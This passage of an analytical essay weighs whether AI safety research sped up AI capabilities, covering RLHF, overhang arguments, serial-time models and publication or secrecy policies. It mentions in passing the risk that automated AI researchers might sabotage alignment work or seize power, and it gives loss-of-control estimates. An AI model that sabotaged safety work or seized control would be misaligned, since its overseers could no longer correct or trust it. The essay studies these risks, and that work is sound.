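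Only the techniques matter to a researcher deciding whether to publish a method. The wider count, which includes more than techniques, is the right one for judging whether AI would have advanced more slowly if nobody had worried about its safety, but only if that worry caused the work being counted.

Two of Ngo's claims are in tension here. He thinks people often used safety arguments to justify what they already wanted to do. If this is true of Amodei, he would probably have scaled up GPT-2 anyway, and the safety movement deserves less of the blame. A more sincere safety motive would explain more of the acceleration. Ngo thinks Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China, and a commenter under *What just happened?* remembers Amodei staying up late to code and realising that he could be really good at machine learning.

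An insincere argument can still have effects if other people believe it. The case for WebGPT attracted researchers who might otherwise have worked on something else. Concern about AI also helped create the laboratories, since Legg was giving talks about the danger before he co-founded DeepMind.

Safety motives have also caused delays. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT and did not release it for fear of starting a race. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that he gave the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never made this a firm public promise, and people who follow the company think it had dropped the policy by June 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, so holding back Claude delayed the chatbot boom by a few months at most.

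### A world in which nobody worried

In one published alternative history, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Altman or DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Engineers still invent the transformer, because it runs well on many chips at once, but nobody hurries to make it bigger. The public discovers language models in 2025, as office software. Companies then notice the benefits of scale, and by the beginning of 2027 they are spending billions of dollars on training and using very powerful models internally, with hardly any safety research to draw on. Early chatbots arrive years later than they really did, but the most dangerous systems arrive at about the time people in our world fear they will.

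The author admits that a story is not evidence, and this one also depends on a convenient supply of chips. In the story, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, licenses its technology to several other firms during the pandemic, so chip production is already growing quickly when AI companies start to want more. Without that, AI companies that started late would probably have been short of chips, because demand for AI pays for much of the supply. The story therefore shows what a full catch-up would require, but gives little reason to expect one.

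Nobody has made a careful estimate of the whole movement's effect. One commenter under *What just happened?* guessed that it sped up AI by two to four years at most, but showed no calculation. Ngo himself rejects Hao's view that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, since computing was getting cheaper for everyone, so the debate is about timing. A speedup of a few years seems possible for the first large models, because few people with money believed in them, but less plausible for the models that followed, since Google had invented the transformer and had the chips to scale it up.

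### Whether the speed bought any safety

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing tasks that are hard to check, replied to Ngo. He agreed that alignment work had often made AI more profitable, and thought this almost inevitable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are failures of alignment. But he wanted the benefits counted too. For example, he said, today's models could be doing much more damage, and they could have reasoned in a form that people can't read. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but put most of this down to luck.

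Safety-minded people also defended speeding up AI by arguing that it would reduce an overhang. Ngo's main objection is that they applied this argument to one ingredient of AI after another. Those who wanted better algorithms assumed that chips would limit progress, and those who wanted more investment assumed that something else would. If safety-minded people find reasons to speed up every ingredient, nothing is left to slow progress later. Ngo also recalls Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would relieve a compute overhang. Altman later planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have made any overhang worse. This is a good reason to doubt that Altman was acting on the argument, but it is little evidence about Christiano, who had no such plans.

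A commenter defended a narrower version of the argument, which concerns only how long the world spends with nearly dangerous AI. If that stage comes earlier, fewer chips exist and progress through it is slower.

To estimate the size of this benefit, suppose that the stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and that the speed of research rises with the square root of the stock. If the dangerous stage starts a year early, research during it runs slower by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6. A stage that would have lasted six months then lasts about nine and a half. The world loses 12 months of preparation and gains three and a half months at the critical stage, so the trade is worthwhile only if a month at that stage is worth more than three ordinary months. Christiano believes it is, because he expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to posing a real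 risk.

The gain disappears if whatever brings the dangerous stage forward also brings chip purchases forward, as ChatGPT seems to have done. The commenter acknowledged this problem. Marks defends much of Christiano's record but called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". The arguments were coherent, but they applied much better to research that few investors would notice than to a product that started a boom.

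### Algorithms and compute

The overhang argument is also weaker if chips are not the main limit on progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan can see training records that outsiders can't, so this is strong evidence about Anthropic's own models.

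If algorithms matter this much, a few people with good ideas could speed up AI disproportionately, as Ngo believes. But Kaplan's finding does not apply to the work central to Ngo's history. Between 2018 and 2020, Amodei's main contribution was to use far more compute on a design Google had invented. Kaplan was the first author of the scaling laws paper, which argued for that approach.

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find and test better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable algorithms help more as training compute grows, which makes the effects of compute and algorithms hard to separate. Safety-minded people who attracted money for chips may therefore have sped up algorithmic progress too, even if they invented no algorithms themselves.

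### How often safety research needs the best models

Amodei's defence of scaling and Anthropic's reason for staying near the frontier both assume that safety researchers need very capable models. A September 2026 study tested this assumption on 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. The study used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate how much each one's central result depended on frontier models, the most capable available at the time. It obtained scores for 477 of them.

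| Group | Older or smaller models were enough, or no model was necessary | Stronger models helped | A frontier model was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scored work | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most cited quarter | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Work involving frontier laboratories | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |

The share of papers that needed a frontier model ranged from zero among the 43 theoretical papers to 8.9 percent in research on monitoring and controlling models that might misbehave, where a weak model can't provide a realistic test.

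The overall figure stayed low when the study's author tried three versions of the instructions on a sample of 100 papers. Between 0 and 5 percent of the papers fell in the top category under each version, including one deliberately favourable to the laboratories' view. However, the author checked only ten classifications by hand, and none of them was in that category. The study also leaves out the laboratories' unpublished work, which probably depends most on the newest models.

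These figures measure how much safety research depends on capabilities, whereas a capability externality is the effect of safety research on capabilities. A study of a tiny model can help someone build a better large one, as the work on induction heads did, and a paper that needs a frontier model may not improve the next one. We therefore can't use the 2.7 percent figure to estimate how much safety research sped up AI.

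It does help in judging whether the acceleration was worthwhile. If safety researchers can usually work with models that are a year or two old, they rarely need their own employer to be first, which weakens the case for racing to the frontier for safety's sake. But those older models exist only because someone once built them at the frontier. The share of work that needed no stronger model fell from 88.0 percent in 2019–2022 to 61.3 percent in 2023, probably because capable chat models had just become available. Safety research has clearly benefited from progress in capabilities, but most of it could have been done with older models.

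### Automated safety research

Safety work is hardest to distinguish from capability work when AI systems do the research. Many people hope that models will soon do most of the work of aligning their successors. Those models would need to form hypotheses, write code, run experiments and interpret the results, which are the same skills that capability research requires.

Christiano expects automated AI research to have large consequences for capabilities. He joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026, and in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), he describes a feedback loop in which automated researchers improve the algorithms that produce better automated researchers. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano estimates that this will take between several months and several years.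 He thinks the field could make more algorithmic progress in the six months after full automation than it has made since the transformer was invented. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three.

In the hopeful version that Marks describes, each generation of AI must be capable enough to help make the next one safe, and must not sabotage that work or seize power. Improving AI's research skills is therefore part of the safety plan. Supporters can reasonably reply to Ngo that capability gains do less harm to safety if AI systems will do most of the alignment work. Ngo doubts that the gains will favour safety. He finds it easy to imagine that a project to automate alignment research a few years ago would have invented reasoning models.

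The balance depends on which kind of research automation speeds up more. If it made capability research ten times as fast and safety research only five times as fast, the field would reach each new level of capability with half as much new safety work as it would have done without automation. Capability research seems more likely to get the larger speedup because, as Marks notes, safety work often involves tasks that are hard to score, such as investigating an incident and writing an accurate report, and AI has sped up such tasks much less. Safety researchers could try to make models better at these tasks, but this would also remove one of the main limits on general capabilities.

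A developer could compensate by moving effort to safety. In this example, a company that had spent 10 percent of its research effort on safety and the rest on capabilities would have to raise that share to about 18 percent to keep the old balance. But laws, international agreements and outside reviews would still take about as long as they do now, however many automated researchers the company assigned to safety. Giving them enough time would require slowing development, which Christiano lists among the steps that companies can take on their own.

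## How researchers can weigh the risk beforehand

A researcher has to decide whether to start a safety project, and whom to tell about the results, long before anyone can run an ablation or look back at what happened. For years, many assumed that their choice made no difference. *Project Proposal*, a forum post written during the debate over releasing GPT-2, describes a near-consensus that safety researchers need not worry much about advancing capabilities, because someone else would probably do the same work within six months. The writer mostly agreed, but knew of no systematic attempt to check this, and suspected that people believed it partly because it let them carry on with their research.

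Rediscovery within six months would be much faster than Clancy's figures suggest, so researchers shouldn't assume it by default.

### Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote their questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. In the part on capabilities, researchers explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and describe one way in which it could speed up general capabilities or bring catastrophic risks closer. They then tick a box for each of these statements that is true:

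- The work advances tasks that capability researchers usually study.
- It improves, or helps research on, general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness, carrying out clear instructions or giving models access to the internet.
- General cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well people do at the skill in question.
- It advances safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities or the study of AI.

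The questionnaire would have flagged InstructGPT for instructions and helpfulness, and WebGPT for internet access. This is limited evidence that it can identify risks beforehand, because both systems came out before the questionnaire and may have influenced its list. The work on induction heads, which later helped inspire H3, is a harder test. A strict reader would tick the last box because the work advanced the study of AI, but would then have to tick it for almost every interpretability paper.

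The worked examples show how much depends on the judgement of the person filling in the form. In one, Hendrycks and Mazeika assess Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments faster, the researchers had modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that this contributes to capability research, but leave the box for general goals empty because other tools already gave similar speedups. That is probably correct, but they were assessing their own paper.

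Another example covers a 2017 paper on adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to fool it. The method made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures and required more computation to train them, so it seemed to carry no risk of advancing capabilities. Other researchers later found that a version of it improved language models. The example mentions this improvement but leaves the boxes empty because the original paper did not include it. A researcher can therefore fill in the form honestly and still miss capability advances that the work later leads to.

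The form also handles commercial appeal badly. It has a box to tick for methods that strongly trade off against capabilities or economic usefulness, since competition may discourage companies from adopting them. A method that makes a model easier to sell leaves that box unticked and so looks better. Some supporters of this approach accept that safer systems are more likely to reach the market, but consider the effect very small compared with working on capabilities directly. ChatGPT is a strong counterexample. These supporters argue more convincingly that a broad enough version of this worry would rule out even talking about AI's dangers, since that also draws attention and money to the field.

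### Comparing the help to each side

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed that researchers deciding when to publish interpretability work compare how easily a finding helps alignment with how easily it helps capabilities. Researchers would publish low-risk work widely and show high-risk work to a few trusted people first.

The two quantities are hard to separate, however. Hobbhahn and Chan think that the more useful interpretability becomes for alignment, the more useful it will probably be for capabilities. A minor finding and a major one could then have the same ratio, although misjudging the major one would do far more damage. They also expect a few publishing decisions to account for most of the total effect, so five harmless papers are little evidence that a sixth, more important one will be harmless.

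Two researchers whose opinions they collected thought the choice of project mattered more than the choice to publish. Nanda argued that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Stephen Casper agreed that it is often better to avoid such work, and added that anyone who does it should have no financial stake in the outcome. This advice is easy to follow at the start of a project, but only if researchers can tell by then what they will find.

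### The argument from serial time

Soares thinks that even work that advances alignment more than capabilities usually does more harm than good. In his simplified model, aligning human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of these, for example 180 people working for five years. The other 100 consist of four chunks that take 25 years each, however many people help. If human-level AI is 26 years away and a project brings it forward by two years, nobody can finish any of the four chunks in time, even if the project also completes all 900 shareable person-years.

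The conclusion changes if safety work is less serial. Suppose the last 100 person-years come in ten chunks of ten years, and 30 people work on alignment throughout. In 26 years they do 780 person-years of work, which is too little. A project that shortens the available time by two years but contributes 300 person-years of shareable work brings the total to 24 × 30 + 300 = 1,020, which is enough. The same project achieves nothing with Soares's 25-year chunks.

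Even if a piece of safety research takes 25 years, losing two years matters only if human-level AI would otherwise have arrived 25 to 27 years from now. If it is 40 years away, the remaining 38 years are enough, and if it is 20 years away, the research would not have been finished anyway. For someone who thinks the date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 40 years, the chance that a two-year shift makes the difference is 2/40, or 5 percent. For a one-week shift, it is about 0.05 percent. The argument is therefore much stronger against building a frontier laboratory than against publishing an ordinary safety paper.

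Soares uses historical examples to argue that some research comes in long serial chunks. He thinks Einstein's general relativity needed years of one person's concentrated thought, and that fields often have to wait for a new generation to replace bad concepts. He chose these examples to illustrate his point, so they don't show how much of alignment research is like this. He expects theory to be the most serial part and observation of existing models the least, so he is more willing to accept some capability risk from theoretical work, provided that researchers don't publish major advances. He also warns that if an unusual idea does advance AI, it is more likely than a mainstream one to advance it by a lot, because nobody else is about to have it.

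### Multiplying three guesses

One forum commenter argued that people who worry about this should put numbers on it, and offered a formula:

harm / benefit = *A* × *B* × *C*.

*A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. *B* is how much a safety researcher who ignores side effects advances capabilities, relative to what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. *C* is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. While safety researchers produce a month of safety progress, they also add *A* × *B* months of capability progress, which does *A* × *B* × *C* times as much harm as the safety progress does good.

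The commenter guessed 1 to 10 percent for *A*, 10 percent for *B* and 10 for *C*, which makes the harm 1 to 10 percent of the benefit. In the table, *C* stays at 10 while *A* and *B* vary.

| Side effect per safety researcher (*B*) | Harm as a share of benefit if *A* is 1% | Harm as a share of benefit if *A* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

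If *B* is above 100 percent, safety research does more harm than good. The commenter thought *B* was the main source of disagreement, because other people seemed to put it near 100 percent, or near 1,000 percent for good alignment work. Ngo's history of the laboratories suggests that *B* was high for a few people around 2019, while most interpretability research so far suggests a low value.

*C* can also change the conclusion. The commenter considered 10 a cautious figure for the time, thought it had been much lower in the past, and expected it to rise as more of society prepares for AI. Soares in effect argues that *C* is far larger. If *A* and *B* are both 10 percent, *C* would have to reach 100 for the harm to equal the benefit.

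The commenter's final estimate was about 1 percent, because chips, experience with products and other factors also bring AI closer, and capability research might account for less than 30 percent of the total progress. Avoiding risky topics can also hurt safety research. If safety researchers gave up 30 percent of their possible topics, they would crowd into the rest and get in each other's way. The commenter guessed this would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting back evenly on all topics.

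An average over the whole field is a poor guide to a single project, since RLHF and data filtering have very different side effects. It is simpler to multiply the project's expected time shift by *C* and compare that with its safety gain. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI a few days closer. If that means four days and *C* is 10, the work was worthwhile only if it advanced the whole field's safety research by more than 40 days. If *C* was 2 at the time, the threshold would have been eight days.

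### Adding a spillover to a compute budget

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* includes a similar side effect in its model of a developer dividing its chips. In the versions with a spillover, each unit of compute for safety research advances capabilities as much as 0.2 units of compute for capability research. This multiplies the speed of capability research by

√[(*x* + 0.2*s*) / (*x*₀ + 0.2*s*₀)],

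where *x* and *s* are the shares of compute that go to capability and safety research, and *x*₀ and *s*₀ are their reference values of 50 and 5 percent. Suppose that the developer raises the safety share to 14.5 percent at its customers' expense. The multiplier is then √(0.529/0.51), or about 1.018. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts, and at this speed the period ends about six days early.

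The model assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe without the extra safety research. That research lowers the chance to 58.1 percent if there is no spillover and 58.7 percent if there is. The spillover cancels about 4 percent of the safety gain, which is within the forum commenter's range of 1 to 10 percent. Nobody has measured either the 0.2 in the model or the 10 percent in the forum estimate, so this agreement is not independent confirmation.

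If the compute comes out of capability research instead, capability progress slows, because each unit moved removes one unit of capability work and the spillover replaces only 0.2 units.

In the model, uncertainty about the spillover matters more than the spillover itself. A regulator caps the loss of service to customers. If safety research also brings better models sooner, customers lose less service, so a regulator who knew this could require more safety research and cut the risk by another 5.4 percentage points. Learning whether there is a spillover is worth more to the regulator than learning whether safety research is especially unproductive.

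Companies don't yet keep the records needed to answer the question. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, based on rough labels for a single week. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for independent audits of their internal controls but doesn't require a set amount of compute for safety research. To enforce such a requirement, auditors would also have to check how much the safety work advanced capabilities.

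### Rules for funding and sharing

The US National Science Foundation built a rule of this kind into a grant programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which has since closed. The foundation and two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, offered $20 million over two years. They excluded proposals that would improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

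Reviewers can apply this rule to a written proposal, and it stops people from claiming safety money for making models bigger. But it is narrower than a ban on capability externalities. One forum commenter noted that it might not exclude a tool for understanding models that is more useful for improving them than for making them safe. RLHF might also have passed, since it hardly changed GPT-4's exam scores.

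Song and colleagues similarly limited their research priorities to work that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". They also identified research that competing companies and countries would want to share, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. This suggests quickly checking whether a developer would gladly give the result to a rival. A result that offers little competitive advantage probably does little for capabilities. However, OpenAI published its RLHF research for years before the method became valuable, so willingness to share shows only how valuable a developer thinks a result is at the time.

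The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Soares then led, adopted a much stricter rule. MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that it would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety.

Soares explained the policy with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, which makes a result more trustworthy but no faster to compute. If MIRI's ideas were like that, MIRI should share them as widely as possible. Probability theory by itself cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering methods that can. Soares thought it could take five or ten years to learn which example a new idea resembled.

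The policy was also meant to help researchers think. Some had noticed that they avoided promising ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether the ideas were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and assess its risks only if they wanted to release it.

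Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems. *Project Proposal* accepts MIRI's case for secrecy but suggests that secrecy could also limit the institute's influence. It argues that a widely admired paper would give MIRI credibility with machine learning researchers, even if the paper advanced capabilities a little.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the policy would at least generate data about its consequences. The data have been hard to interpret. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Outsiders could do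 little to help him find out, because they had not seen the work. By 2024, MIRI had become so pessimistic about solving alignment in time that it made public communication and policy its top priority, aiming for an international agreement to halt frontier development for a very long time.

Sharing results only with trusted groups avoids some of these drawbacks. But when someone in the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal asked how this could work across several organisations, nobody had a tested answer. One suggestion was a private website where authors choose their readers, who sign a promise not to use the work to advance capabilities. Independent researchers might struggle to join such a group. A safety team at an AI company would most naturally share results with its own colleagues, but some of them are building the next frontier model.

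The harm done by secrecy also depends on how the work is supposed to help. Delaying publication of a half-finished theory may do little harm, and MIRI argued that few outsiders were using its early ideas. A method for filtering dangerous biology out of training data makes nobody safer until developers adopt it, so keeping it secret would eliminate almost all of its value.

### How well people predict the effects

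All of these rules require a forecast. In the best-documented one, Christiano underestimated by a factor of about 100 the model size that debate and similar methods would need. He was wrong about the safety benefit, which researchers tend to examine less sceptically than the possible harm. Few people also foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. Both errors made early work on RLHF look better than it was, but one case can't show that forecasts usually err in that direction.

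Researchers have an incentive to publish, because publishing brings citations and job offers, while nobody gets credit for work left undone. *Project Proposal* reports that its author gave up several ambitious capability projects that might have greatly helped their career, and each time saw someone else do the same thing soon afterwards. Such experiences are a biased sample for judging whether restraint is pointless, because people notice when someone else publishes an idea they gave up but have no occasion to notice when nobody does.

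Beginners may instead overestimate the risk. Nanda often meets newcomers to interpretability who are very anxious about advancing capabilities. He tells them that a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough.

A team that keeps a method secret could help correct these biases by writing it down in a dated note and measuring how long others take to find it. MIRI and the AI companies could publish these dates once the ideas are common knowledge. A few dozen cases would be better evidence on the six-month assumption than anything available now.

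### A short procedure

A researcher can combine the useful parts of these rules in an hour or two:

1. Name the route by which the work could advance AI. It might improve models directly, give others an idea to build on, make a product easier to sell, or attract people and attention.
2. Name the substitute. Write down what developers would use without the work, and which teams are close to the same result. If no team comes to mind, don't assume that one exists.
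3. Estimate the time shift for the level of capability that causes the most concern, and give a probability for each possible size.
4. Estimate the safety gain in the same units, and say who would have to adopt the work for the gain to happen.
5. Record the forecast before starting, update it before publishing, and set a date for checking it.

Suppose a team has a better way to grade mathematical proofs. It sees a 20 percent chance that publishing will bring powerful AI forward by five days and an 80 percent chance of no effect, so the expected shift is one day. If *C* is 10, the harm equals the loss of ten days of safety progress. The team expects the method to advance the field's safety research by 21 days, so it should publish. If the chance of a five-day shift were 50 percent, the harm would equal 25 days and the team should not publish.

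Nobody will be able to check whether those five days were real, so the team should also forecast things it can check. For example, it might put a 60 percent chance on an AI company reporting within a year that it has trained a model with the method, and a 70 percent chance on an outside safety team using it to find a fault in a model. The team can grade each forecast with the Brier score, which here is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 60 percent forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

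A single team would need many years to collect enough forecasts to learn much from its average score. A funder could collect enough sooner by asking for two or three forecasts in every grant application and for the outcomes in every final report.
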